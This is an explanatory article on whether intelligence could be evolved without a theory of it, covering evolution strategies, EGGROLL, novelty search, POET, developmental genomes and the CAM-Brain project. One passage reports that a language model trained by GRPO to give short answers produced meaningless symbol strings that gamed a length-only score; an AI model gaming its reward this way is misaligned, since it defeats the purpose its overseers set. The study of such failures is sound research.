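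In Ba and colleagues' experiments, evolution strategies moved the models' connection strengths over 40 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. A low effective dimension would also explain this drift, because noise in directions that don't affect the score never gets corrected and so keeps building up. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) gives roughly this explanation.

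Changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the training task may still affect other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that a model trained on Countdown gradually got worse at an unrelated test of common sense, even after it had stopped improving at Countdown. Ba and colleagues mostly didn't find such losses, and attributed the earlier result to a training set of only 200 examples. Either way, selecting for one ability doesn't protect the others, so a builder who wants general intelligence would need a fitness function that covers all of them.

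#### Training from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that made training with evolution strategies about a hundred times faster for models with billions of connection strengths. A layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others has about 16.8 million strengths, and creating a variation of it ordinarily takes a random number for each one. EGGROLL can instead draw two lists of 4,096 random numbers, 8,192 in total, and multiply every number in one list by every number in the other. Graphics processors can test many such variations together. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that this shortcut increases the error by only 0.098% for a layer of this size.

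Most of the large EGGROLL experiments also began with trained models. One model, with 14 billion connection strengths, went from 13% to 30% accuracy on a set of competition maths problems in 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. But Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from random connection strengths, which is closer to what the claim requires. It had six layers and learned to predict text one character at a time. Its error, measured as the average amount of information needed to correct its prediction for each character, was 3.40 bits per byte. A network of similar size but different design, trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of text per update, reached 3.58.

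Evolution performed better, but it needed a population of 1,048,576 and about 180 times as much computing. Smaller populations did worse, and a population of two did much worse. Neither network was good. The file compressor gzip needs only about 2.9 bits per byte for a standard sample of Wikipedia, though the networks were tested on different text.

Thirty variations per update were enough to adjust a trained model with billions of connection strengths, but a tiny untrained model needed around a million to do well. Low effective dimension seems to result largely from training a model on text with gradient descent. Success at adjusting trained large language models is therefore poor evidence that evolution strategies could have trained those models from scratch.

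### Networks without biological wiring

None of these searches began with facts about how neurons in a brain connect. The experimenters used standard engineering designs or let the structure grow from almost nothing. Their results are evidence about how well evolutionary search works, but not about whether wiring rules from real brains would make it work better.

Evolution strategies do have an advantage when the cell models are realistic. Many real neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, so gradually strengthening a connection often changes nothing until it suddenly adds a pulse. A score based on such pulses has no useful slope at most points. Engineers who use gradient descent have to replace the pulse with a smooth curve when they calculate slopes, but an evolution strategy can score the network as it is. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies*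 (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks that send such pulses.

### Does the fitness function contain a theory of intelligence?

In all these experiments, a person chose how to score fitness, such as by metres walked, points in a game or correct answers to puzzles. A critic of the claim can object that a good enough fitness function for intelligence would already be a theory of intelligence, which the builders hoped to do without.

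This objection leaves out the difference between recognising a good result and explaining how to produce it. A program that marks Countdown puzzles only has to check arithmetic. It contains nothing about how to find an answer or which circuits would help. Similarly, a builder could test a candidate brain's behaviour without knowing the cognitive function of any part of it.

Even so, builders need to know a lot about the behaviour they want. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Because the score measured only length, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy didn't do this in their runs. They suggested that a trick scores badly when most nearby variations of the network don't share it. That may help against some mistakes in a fitness function, but not against one that rewards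 the wrong behaviour in every nearby network too.

The score also has to reward partial success, but a random network and all its variations would get every Countdown puzzle wrong. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with models, already trained by gradient descent, that sometimes got close. When Sarkar and colleagues started from scratch, they scored how well networks predicted text, where even a slight improvement raises the score. This method doesn't require defining intelligence, but it relies on a huge amount of text written by intelligent people.

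### Searching without a target

Stanley and Joel Lehman responded to the problem of partial success with novelty search, which drops the goal altogether. It rewards a network for behaving differently from those the search has already seen:

novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours so far

In their best-known experiment, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze, and its behaviour was defined as the place where it ended up. An ordinary fitness function scored robots by how close they got to the exit. In a difficult maze, this led them into dead ends near the exit, because the correct route first went away from it. NEAT solved that maze in 3 of 40 runs when it selected for closeness to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it selected for novelty. Once the search had filled the dead ends with robots, a new robot could count as novel only by ending up somewhere else.

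Novelty search is a good answer to the idea that a search must measure progress towards its goal, but Lehman and Stanley still had to decide which differences counted as novel. They compared robots by final position, which suited a maze well because there were few possible positions and one of them was the exit. When they opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new positions by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze only about 5 times in 100. A brain can behave in vastly more ways than a robot in a maze, and most of them are useless. A builder would therefore need some idea of which differences in behaviour matter for thinking in order to choose a suitable measure.

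Researchers on open-ended evolution try to avoid a fixed goal in another way, by letting the problems evolve together with the networks that solve them. In 2019 Rui Wang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune built POET, a system in which simulated two-legged walkers learned to cross obstacle courses. Mutations produced new courses, and POET kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. An evolution strategy improved the walkers, and POET sometimes moved one to a different course if it did better there. This is close to Hillis's plan for boxes that evolve to be harder to control. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the same evolution strategy couldn't solve when it started on them directly, and their success depended on a series of intermediate courses that nobody had designed.

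POET still worked within limits set by people. The courses could vary only in features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, and the walkers' score depended on how far they got. Such a system might keep producing better walkers forever but never anything that could reason, unless its designers made the environment require reasoning.

Supporters of open-ended evolution find it encouraging that natural selection produced intelligence without a goal. But a search without a goal might use nearly all its computing on well-adapted organisms with little intelligence.

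## Experiments in which a small genome wires a network

Rolls and Stringer (2000), in *On the design of neural networks in the brain by genetic evolution*, used what biologists know about the brain's wiring, which most neuroevolution experiments ignore. They wrote genes that describe whole classes of neuron and used a genetic algorithm to search for networks that could learn. The genome specifies wiring and learning rules but no individual connections, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of the claim.

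### Genes for classes of neuron

Anatomists can often say how many synapses one class of neuron receives from another. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, each neuron in the CA3 class receives about 50 synapses from granule cells, 3,600 from the entorhinal cortex and 12,000 from other CA3 neurons. Rolls and Stringer proposed that the genome sets approximate numbers like these, and that chance determines which individual neurons connect. In their simulation, 4 genes describe each class and 14 more describe the connections from one class to another.

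| What the genes describe | Number of genes | What they set |
|---|---|---|
| A class of neuron | 4 | Number of neurons, firing threshold, steepness of the response, share of neurons active at once |
| Where connections come from | 3 | Size of the source region, how connections spread over it, number of connections per neuron |
| Effect of a connection | 2 | Excites or inhibits; adds to other inputs or divides them |
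| Starting strengths | 4 | Zero, constant, random or dependent on distance, with three numbers for their size and spread |
| Learning | 5 | Learning rule, speed, largest single change, highest and lowest strength |

Two classes of neurons that can connect to themselves and to each other need 64 genes. With 100 neurons in each class, the connections from one class to the other can have 10,000 separate strengths. The genome doesn't specify these individually, so the network has to learn them.

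The search used a population of 100 genomes with random starting values. The program usually built and tested 20 networks from each genome, choosing the connections afresh each time, and averaged their scores. Genomes with higher scores were more likely to become parents. The program mixed the genomes of 40% of parent pairs and gave each gene a 5% chance of changing to a new random value.

Rolls and Stringer set three tasks, all using patterns of 100 ones and zeros:

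| Task | What the network had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern association | Learn ten pairs of patterns, then produce one of each pair when given the other | Every run eventually produced perfect networks |
| Autoassociation | Learn ten patterns, then complete each one from its first half | Most runs reached the best possible score, about 0.996 |
| Competitive learning | Sort 20 patterns into five groups of similar ones, with no information about the groups | Runs produced networks that sorted well |

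Scores rose in jumps, and the jumps that Rolls and Stringer describe all came within the first 17 generations. Two of them came with a change in the learning rule, and others with changes in the starting strengths or the firing threshold. Plain Hebbian learning never scored above about 0.26 on pattern association when they tested it separately. Most of the best genomes for that task used the covariance rule instead:

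Δw = k(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)

Here x and y are the activities of the two neurons, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, and k is the learning rate. If half the neurons are active at any time, both averages are 0.5. A connection then gains 0.25k when its two neurons are both active or both silent, and loses 0.25k when only one is active. Plain Hebbian learning only strengthens connections, so the patterns interfere with each other.

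For competitive learning, selection usually favoured a different rule, which limits the total strength of the connections to each neuron and so stops one neuron from responding to every pattern. That rule never appeared in the best genomes for the other two tasks. Selection therefore matched learning rules to tasks without any information about why they suited each other, as claimed.

But Rolls and Stringer had supplied much of the answer. Two of the eight learning rules they made available could solve pattern association perfectly, so about 25 of the first 100 random genomes would have contained a suitable rule. Selection only had to keep it and combine it with suitable starting strengths. They also chose tasks that a single layer of neurons can solve in a well-understood way, because this let them define a good fitness function. In the two memory tasks, the training procedure forced the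 output neurons to fire in the correct pattern while the network learned.

Most runs also depended on a setting that Rolls and Stringer chose by hand, the share of neurons active at once. When they let the threshold and steepness of the neurons' response evolve instead, pattern association still worked but autoassociation rarely did. The autoassociation network feeds its output back into itself ten times, so a small error in the threshold, which sets how easily a neuron fires, grows with each pass and can make the search fail. Real brains use inhibitory neurons to control overall firing, and Rolls and Stringer expected that adding some would make the search succeed.

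Rolls and Stringer also estimated how many genes a whole brain would need under this scheme. If each class receives connections from five classes, it needs 4 + 5 × 14 = 74 genes. A network of five classes needs 370, and 100 such networks need 37,000. That was below the 60,000 to 80,000 genes biologists thought people had in 2000, but the current count is about 20,000. The scheme could still fit if many areas of cortex share one design, as they suggested, but they also thought a real genome might need several genes to do the work of one in the simulation.

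Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass later tested wiring rules with less help from learning, using an evolution strategy to set the probability of a connection between different types of simulated neuron. The resulting networks could do some simple computations without learning any connection strengths, but only if they contained a substantial number of neuron types. This supports the idea that wiring rules can produce cognitive function. It also suggests that anyone building a network from an anatomical description that lumps many neuron types together may leave out something essential.

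### Turning a short genome into a large network

Rolls and Stringer's genome leaves individual connections to chance, but other developmental encodings produce a definite pattern by applying a few rules many times. Some use an L-system, a set of rewriting rules that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced in 1968 to describe how plants and other organisms grow. In *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, Stuy and Weddington (2026) used one in which every letter turns into a square of four smaller parts.

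A network of four neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose the genome has three rules, each of which lists the parts in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right:

- S → A B B A
- A → 0 1 1 0
- B → 0 0 1 0

Expanding S gives a square with A in two opposite corners and B in the other two. Expanding each letter again gives a table of connections, where 1 means that the neuron in that row sends a connection to the neuron in that column:

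| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 connect to each other, and so do neurons 3 and 4. Each pair also sends one connection to the other pair. A mutation that changes the single 1 in rule B to a 0 removes both connections between the pairs. In a direct encoding, removing them would take two mutations.

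The rules save almost no space here, because they use 15 symbols to describe a table of 16 entries. The saving grows with the size of the network. In a simplified version of their method, Stuy and Weddington showed that each doubling of the number of neurons adds only 20 symbols. A network of 256 neurons needs 145 symbols, whereas a full table needs 65,536 entries. But those rules can produce at most 2²¹⁶ of the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible tables, so the search can succeed only if some of the tables they can produce are good ones.

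#### Patterns from the positions of neurons

Kenneth Stanley, who had found direct encoding to be the main limitation of NEAT, developed an alternative called HyperNEAT with David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci. Every neuron in the main network has a position. A second, much smaller network takes the positions of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them. NEAT evolves only this small network, and the program runs it once for every possible pair of neurons. If its output falls with distance, for example, each neuron connects most strongly to its neighbours, whatever the size of the main network. In 2009 Stanley and his colleagues reported networks of over eight million connections that could do a simple visual task.

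*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026), a preprint, used HyperNEAT to wire simulated animals that had to keep working while their brains grew. One brain, loosely modelled on a young fish's, grew from 80 to 164 neurons between its senses and its muscles. The other had an invented ring shape and grew from 20 to 296. The animals had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light. Each run evolved 100 small networks for 200 generations.

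Networks evolved at only one age generally failed at other ages. When the small network also received the animal's age as an input and evolved with tests at several ages, it produced brains that worked throughout growth. Three test ages were often enough. So a short rule can describe a series of working brains, at least for simple steering. But Fehrman and colleagues prescribed where and when neurons appeared and which areas could connect, so the search had to find only the pattern of connections within that plan.

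#### Matching genetic labels

A more biological approach gives neurons chemical labels and lets the labels determine which neurons connect. In 2020 István Kovács, Dániel Barabási and Albert-László Barabási described this with the formula

B = X O Xᵀ

where B is the table of connections, X lists which genes are active in each neuron, and O states which pairs of genes lead to a synapse. Xᵀ is the same list with its rows and columns exchanged. Suppose neuron 1 uses gene P, neuron 2 uses gene Q and neuron 3 uses both. If the only rule is that P connects to Q, then neuron 1 connects to neurons 2 and 3, while neuron 3 connects to neuron 2 and to itself.

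For 1,000 neurons and 16 genes, X and O have 16,256 entries between them, compared with a million in a full table of connections. But X still has a row for every neuron, so the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, with 16 labels each, would need 1.6 trillion entries, over 250 times as many bits as the genome can hold. The genome therefore also needs rules that assign the labels as cells divide.

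#### Growing a network from a cell

Some researchers simulate the growth as well. In a neural developmental program, every neuron carries a copy of the same small network, which receives signals from nearby neurons and determines whether to add new ones. Elias Najarro, Shyam Sudhakaran and Sebastian Risi trained the small network in 2023 using both evolutionary search and gradient descent. Eleni Nisioti and colleagues later found that growing neurons had to stay different from one another for the finished network to work well. They kept the neurons different partly by letting them suppress changes in their neighbours.

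MorphoNAS, another such system, uses 54 numbers to describe how chemicals spread across a grid and what cells do in response. A single cell divides, its descendants become neurons, and the neurons send out fibres along the chemical trails. Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and tested them on balancing a pole on a cart. Of these networks, 95.3% did badly and about 1.5% were nearly perfect.

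Random guessing would therefore find an excellent pole balancer after about 65 tries, so the task is a weak test of how well selection can search such genomes. One grown network shown in the paper has only 7 neurons and 13 connections. Its genome holds four times as many numbers as the network has connections, whereas a brain has more connections than its genome has letters.

### Compressed genomes trained by gradient descent

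Several of the best-known results with small genomes don't use selection. One is the genomic bottleneck algorithm, which Zador's group published in PNAS in 2024. As in HyperNEAT, a small "genomic" network generates the connection strengths of a larger one, but gradient descent trains the genomic network. Its inputs are labels that identify the sending and receiving neurons.

The group reported that it could compress several standard networks by orders of magnitude. Before any further learning, the regenerated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. On complex problems, but not simple ones, the compressed networks were better at learning new, related tasks, which supports Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck favours general solutions. The experiments show that short descriptions of capable networks exist, but gradient descent found them, so the experiments aren't evidence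 that selection could find them.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to short-term memory. In one task, a network received a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones. They built the network from copies of a single module and added another copy whenever accuracy passed 98%, so that the network could handle a longer sequence.

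Each new module needs connections from the previous one, which adds 6,400 connection strengths when modules have 80 neurons. Hamidi and colleagues compared training those strengths directly with training a genomic network to generate them. Both methods produced networks that could handle sequences of 40 digits. The genomic network needed far fewer adjustable numbers, and that number barely grew as more modules were added. With small modules, the networks it generated also tolerated random damage better. The result is encouraging because brains also repeat similar circuits, but people designed the module copying and the sequence of lessons, and all the training used gradient descent.

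Barabási and colleagues also used gradient descent in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, treating the labels and matching rules as numbers to train. *A differentiable model for optimizing the genetic drivers of synaptogenesis* (Boccato, Ferrante and Toschi, 2024) develops a more biological version and compares gradient descent with an evolution strategy. In this model, gene activity in two neurons determines how many chances they have to form a synapse, and the matching rules give the probability that each chance succeeds. Boccato and colleagues trained the model to control simple machines, then generated 100 networks from the trained model, with the exact number of synapses drawn at random. They also tested a version that kept the trained matching rules but assigned gene activity by a biologically realistic procedure instead of training it. The table gives the share of networks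 that solved each task.

| Task | Gradient descent | Evolution strategy | Untrained gene activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Drive an underpowered car out of a valley | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Land a spacecraft | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Swing up a two-part pendulum | 63% | 100% | 1% |

Gradient descent was more dependable, although the evolution strategy did better on the pendulum. The last column is more worrying for anyone hoping to start from biological knowledge, because only two of the 400 networks built with realistic gene activity and good matching rules succeeded. The networks worked when training had adjusted the labels of individual neurons, which are the part of the description that would not fit in a genome.

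### Whether compact genomes are easier to search

Two preprints from 2026 compared developmental and direct encodings using selection alone, and got different results. Stuy and Weddington evolved simulated animals that searched for food among barriers. Each animal had a brain of 256 neurons and lived for up to 8,000 steps. Some connections had fixed strengths, and others changed by Hebbian learning, mostly during the first 800 steps. The direct genomes listed all 65,536 possible connections, while the developmental genomes used L-system rules, with about 100 letters for the wiring and 64 numbers for the strengths.

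After 1,000 generations, the best animals with L-system genomes had collected 3,802 pieces of food, averaged across eight runs. The best animals with genomes that listed connections had collected 1,388. All eight L-system runs passed 2,000 pieces within 33 generations, but only four of the other eight runs ever did. Stuy and Weddington then moved the best four populations of each kind to a maze and let them evolve there for another 100 generations. The L-system animals reached 2,455 pieces and the others reached 422.

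The advantage might have come from the starting networks, since even random rules produce regular patterns. To check this, Stuy and Weddington generated a first population from random L-system rules, converted each network to a list of connections and evolved the lists. These runs averaged 1,954, so most of the benefit came from continuing to evolve the rules.

The comparison may still have been unfair to direct encoding. The mutation rate was between 0.5% and 2% per gene. At 1%, a genome of 65,536 entries would get about 655 changes, while an L-system genome would get one or two. Those few changes can still have a large effect, since changing one letter in the first L-system rule can alter a quarter of the network. A fairer test would have tuned the rate separately for each encoding. It would also be useful to compare against NEAT, which uses a direct encoding but starts with small genomes.

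Saad Saoud (2026), in *The Cost of Becoming*, matched the conditions more carefully. He evolved controllers for a simulated walking robot with a direct encoding and with a developmental one, in which the genome set the starting state of a growth process. Both encodings used 34 genes to produce a controller with 34 settings, and both had the same starting genomes, mutation rates and number of tests. Each encoding had 30 runs, each with 64 candidates and 90 generations.

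The median final score was 1.475 with development and 1.610 with direct encoding. The difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.213), so the experiment did not show that either encoding was better overall. But the encodings behaved differently during the search:

| Measure (median) | Direct encoding | Developmental encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Variety in the final population | 2.03 | 3.08 |
| Mutants that still worked | 91% | 65% |
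| Offspring of two good parents that still worked | 99.7% | 76% |
| Change in score from parents' average to offspring | −0.16 | −0.77 |

Growth turned small genetic changes into larger and less predictable changes in the controller. This produced more variety but often destroyed what the parents did well. One clear advantage of growth was that damage early in growth had almost no effect on the finished controller, while damage near the end lowered its score by 1.385.

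Saad Saoud's genomes were as large as the controllers they produced, so his experiment did not test compression, the main reason for using a developmental encoding. The L-system genomes were hundreds of times smaller than the tables they replaced. The results suggest that growing a network has a disadvantage, which compression may outweigh when the network is large and has a regular structure. Neither experiment shows that this holds for networks that do more than steer a simple body.

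### How learning can help evolutionary search

In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published a small simulation showing how learning can help selection even when offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. Their network had 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements was useful. All the others scored the same, so a network with 19 correct settings did no better than one with none.

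Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some of the connections undecided. In the first generation, each gene had a 50% chance of being undecided, a 25% chance of being correct and a 25% chance of being wrong. Each of 1,000 simulated organisms had 1,000 trials in which to guess its undecided settings. It stopped if it found the right combination. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

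1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials it had left. An organism born with all the right connections was therefore 20 times as likely to reproduce as one that never found them.

An organism with ten undecided genes has a one in 1,024 chance that its ten fixed genes are all correct. If they are, only 1,024 combinations of the undecided genes remain, and 1,000 random guesses have about a 62% chance of finding the right one. When organisms with more or fewer undecided genes are included, a successful learner should appear about once in every two generations of random genomes. Without undecided genes, a complete answer would appear about once in every thousand generations.

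Successful learners leave more offspring, and those born with more correct settings learn faster. Selection can therefore favour partly correct genomes, whereas without learning only a fully correct genome would have an advantage. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, wrong genes disappeared within about 20 generations. Many genes remained undecided, because fixing the last few brings little benefit. An organism with five undecided genes needs about 32 guesses on average and scores about 19.4, compared with 20 for one born with every gene correct.

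This helps to explain how 64 genes were enough in Rolls and Stringer's experiment, where learning had to find thousands of connection strengths. But in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning reduced the number of generations needed, not the number of trials. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible arrangements. Animals still benefit, because trying a new behaviour takes far fewer resources than growing a new body. For a programmer, though, every trial takes computing time, so the advantage depends on the learning method being better than random guessing.

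The simulated organisms also recognised the right answer as soon as they found it. An evolving brain would need some internal signal of success, which either the builder or the search would have to provide.

### Evolving the learning rule

Chalmers tried in 1990 to evolve a learning method instead of choosing one. His genome described a formula for changing a connection, using the activity of the sending neuron, the output of the receiving neuron, the correct output, the present strength of the connection and products of these quantities. The fitness function measured how well single-layer networks learned a set of simple classification tasks with that formula. In one run, selection rediscovered the delta rule, which engineers had known for decades:

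Δw = ηx(t − y)

Here x is the input, t is the correct output, y is the actual output and η sets the speed of learning. The result shows that selection can find a useful learning rule without a theory of why it works. But Chalmers had supplied everything the rule needed, and each network received the correct answers during training.

Later experiments did not give the networks correct answers. In 2020 Najarro and Risi used an evolution strategy to find Hebbian-style rules for networks that began each life with random connection strengths. The evolved rules organised the network of a simulated four-legged robot so that it began to walk in fewer than 100 time steps. The robot could also adapt to leg damage it had not encountered during training. However, each connection had its own rule with five numbers, so the genome was five times as long as a list of the connection strengths.

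Rasmus Palm and colleagues imposed a genomic bottleneck on such learning rules and got poor performance. Joachim Pedersen and Risi had more success by gradually merging similar rules during evolution, and the resulting robots coped better with changes to their bodies. These results suggest that compact learning rules exist but can be hard to find if the search starts with a small genome.

Medvid and colleagues asked whether learning could improve the networks they had grown from 54 numbers. They used the rule

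Δw = ηxy − λw

where λw makes connections slowly fade. If η is negative, connections between active neurons get weaker, which is the opposite of Hebbian learning. Medvid and colleagues tested 75 combinations of η and λ on every pole-balancing network. With the best combination for each network, learning added an average of only 2 points to the scores of badly wired networks, out of a possible 500. It added about 61 points for networks that already did fairly well. Learning could improve a working design but could not rescue a bad one.

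For most of the competent networks, a negative η worked better. When Medvid and colleagues let the rule evolve together with the wiring, 70% of the pole-balancing runs also evolved a negative value. In some tests, they doubled gravity or made the pole ten times heavier partway through. Compared with the unchanged task, learning helped more when gravity doubled, but not when the pole got heavier. Networks that learned only from the change onward still got about two-thirds of the benefit of learning throughout.

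No single combination of η and λ suited all the networks. Using the best shared combination lost between 52% and 100% of the improvement that individual tuning achieved. The loss was two to six times greater for grown networks than for random networks of similar size and density. A builder may be unable to fix the settings of a learning rule from neuroscience and let selection shape only the wiring. The search would then have to adjust the settings and the wiring together, which makes it larger but still doesn't require anyone to know what a particular circuit does.

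## Projects that tried to evolve an artificial brain

In 1993, at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, Hugo de Garis set out to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to evolve tens of thousands of small networks, called modules, in purpose-built hardware. People would then connect the modules, and the finished brain would control a robot kitten. His project, CAM-Brain, is a rare attempt at a plan like the one the claim describes, though it used hardly any facts about how real brains are wired.

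The idea came from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring a program can change. When an engineer described them to him in 1992, de Garis realised that the string of bits that sets the wiring could serve as a genome.

### How a module grew

A module was a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells with room for up to 1,152 neurons. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe how the search produced one:

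1. Give each cell a six-bit growth instruction, such as "go straight", "turn left" or "split", and make some of the cells neurons.
2. Let each neuron send growth signals into the empty cells around it. A cell that receives a signal becomes part of a branch, which carries pulses to or from the neuron, and passes the signal on as its instruction directs.
3. Feed pulses into the grown network for up to 1,000 steps and compare its output with a target.
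4. Breed the best of 30 to 100 modules, and repeat for 200 to 600 generations.

The chips had room for only very simple neurons. Each neuron added up its excitatory inputs, subtracted its inhibitory ones and fired if the total passed a threshold. Its signal was limited to a single bit, either a pulse or nothing. De Garis had evolved networks in software a decade earlier with signals of eight to ten bits, and he suspected that single-bit signals made modules harder to evolve.

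To score a module, the machine turned its pulses into a smooth curve by replacing each pulse with a fixed series of values and adding the series together. If the series is 1, 4, 9, 5, −2, for example, two pulses in a row give 1, 5, 13, 14, 3, −2. The best module was the one with the smallest total error over all the time steps:

error = Σ |output − target|

This encoding was developmental, but it didn't compress anything, because every cell had its own instruction. One module's genome took 91,008 bits, so the planned brain of 32,768 modules would have needed about 3 billion. That is nearly half the capacity of the human genome, for a brain with less than a two-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

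De Garis and his colleagues announced that the machine would evolve a module in about a second. But by their own figures, a full-length search could take more than five seconds, because it could require 829 billion cell updates and the machine was designed for at most 152 billion a second. That was still much faster than their previous computer, which took 69 minutes.

### What single modules could do

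The results that de Garis and colleagues published came from software simulations they ran before the machine was finished.

| Module's task | Result |
|---|---|
| Fire if exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 outputs correct after about 20 generations |
| Stay silent for 30 steps, fire for 20, stay silent for 20 | Perfect after about 150 generations, or about 50 with more neurons |
| Produce two timed bursts | 95.7% of the maximum score after about 100 generations |
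| Fire unless a second input is on | 42 more pulses in 90 steps with the second input off |
| Tell a fast square wave from a slower one | 48 more pulses in 90 steps for the fast wave |
| Detect a moving line | 35 more pulses for a moving line than for random dots |

The first task took about 300 tests, with 15 modules tested in each of 20 generations. If the better half of the modules reproduced each time, selection could have added at most about 600 bits of information to the 91,008-bit genome. Nearly all of the genome could therefore stay random, which fits de Garis's guess that such tasks have a great many solutions.

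The group was proudest of the line detector, and compared it with cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, some of which respond only to lines moving in a particular direction. The published test compared just one kind of line, moving down the input grid, with random dots. A module could pass by telling any regular pattern from noise, so the test isn't enough to show that the module detects lines specifically.

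The experimenters also helped the search a good deal through the scoring. In the task with two bursts, a correct output earned 12 points during the first silence but only one during the last, so that the search would get the beginning right first. Even so, they wrote of the line detector that "we have no idea how the circuit does what it does", and considered this a strength of the method.

### Thompson's tone detector

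Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex produced a better-documented example of a circuit that works without a theory of its design. *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Taubes, 1998) reports that Thompson wanted a chip that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He limited the search to 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells and gave it no clock. The task was hard because the cells react in about a billionth of a second, roughly a million times faster than the tones vary.

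Thompson started with 50 random genomes of 1,800 bits. The program loaded each one onto a real chip, played five bursts of each of two tones in random order and scored how much the chip's average output differed between them. After 5,000 generations, or about two weeks, the chip could distinguish the tones using no more than 32 cells. Thompson estimated that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many cells to build a circuit that did this without a clock signal.

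Thompson never fully worked out how the circuit did it. Some of the 32 cells had no direct connection to the main circuit, yet they affected its performance. They may have influenced it through electromagnetic fields, the power supply or the silicon underneath. Engineers normally try to prevent this kind of interference. The circuit also stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees or he moved it to another chip of the same type.

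So a search can find a working circuit even when nobody knows how to design one. In this case it didn't need an accurate model of the components either, because the physical chip supplied their behaviour, including effects that an ordinary simulation would have left out. This is less encouraging for anyone planning to evolve a brain in software, because brains may have evolved to rely just as heavily on the physics of neurons.

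Thompson next planned to evolve a circuit on five chips at once, at very different temperatures, so that only robust designs would score well. This is a sensible remedy, but the experimenter must anticipate the conditions in which the circuit will have to work.

### Who decides what each module is for?

The CAM-Brain project used selection only within modules. In an article for Times Higher Education, de Garis explained that an "evolutionary engineer" would specify the function of each module, and a "brain architect" would decide how the modules connected.

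His group's idea for a machine that reads capital letters shows how much this leaves to people. One module would detect three lines meeting at the middle of the left-hand side, which suggests letters such as E or F. Others would detect other features, further modules would combine the results, and a final group would pick the letter with the strongest signal. Writing this plan requires a theory of how to recognise letters. The only thing the builder doesn't need to know is how the neurons inside each module do their part.

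De Garis and colleagues estimated that an engineer would need half an hour to choose a module's inputs, target and connections, so four engineers could specify 32,000 modules in two years. At that rate, specifying a brain with 100 billion neurons would take one person about 22,000 years, although a large organisation could divide the work. Deciding what each module should do is the greater difficulty. An engineer can easily write a target for a timer, but nobody knows how a real kitten's brain divides up the decision to pounce, or whether it uses parts with separate jobs at all. The group called the design of the kitten's brain its greatest research challenge.

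In the student paper *Building Artificial Brains*, McLennan (1999) pointed out that the group thought a single module was too complex for people to design, yet expected people to design the arrangement of up to 32,000 of them. He found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving the arrangement too.

Evolving the connections between modules would have been possible in principle, but much slower. Each module could receive input from up to 180 others, and naming one module among 32,768 takes 15 bits, so a complete list of connections is about 88 million bits long. At two bits per test, the search would need at least 44 million tests. If each test took a minute of the kitten's behaviour, they would take 84 years on one machine. A short genome that generated the connections, or a task that many arrangements could solve, would greatly reduce the number of tests. But the builders would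 also have had to replace their thousands of simple targets with one score for behaving like a kitten, which raises the usual problem of how to reward partial success.

### What the project delivered

The project's best-known numbers are the machine's neuron counts, which mainly measure memory and don't show whether the neurons can do anything useful together. In *ATR's BILLION NEURON ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*, a talk announced for 1997, de Garis expected to reach a billion neurons on time. By the end of 1998 the planned maximum was about 40 million. The design later grew to about 75 million, and Guinness listed the machine in its 2001 book of records as the world's most complex artificial brain, according to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, an article about the American company that built it.

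The kitten was still a design in March 1999. Testing tens of thousands of candidates on a real robot would have been far too slow, so the group planned to evolve the kitten's movements in simulation. But McLennan reports that the simulation was also too slow. The group switched to a simplified body of blocks and wrote approximate starting values into the first genomes by hand. Evolved modules then made the block kitten walk, veer left, bow and stretch.

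None of the published accounts reports that an assembled brain controlled a robot, or even the simulated kitten. The full title of *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis and Korkin, 2002) still gave real-time robot control as the machine's purpose.

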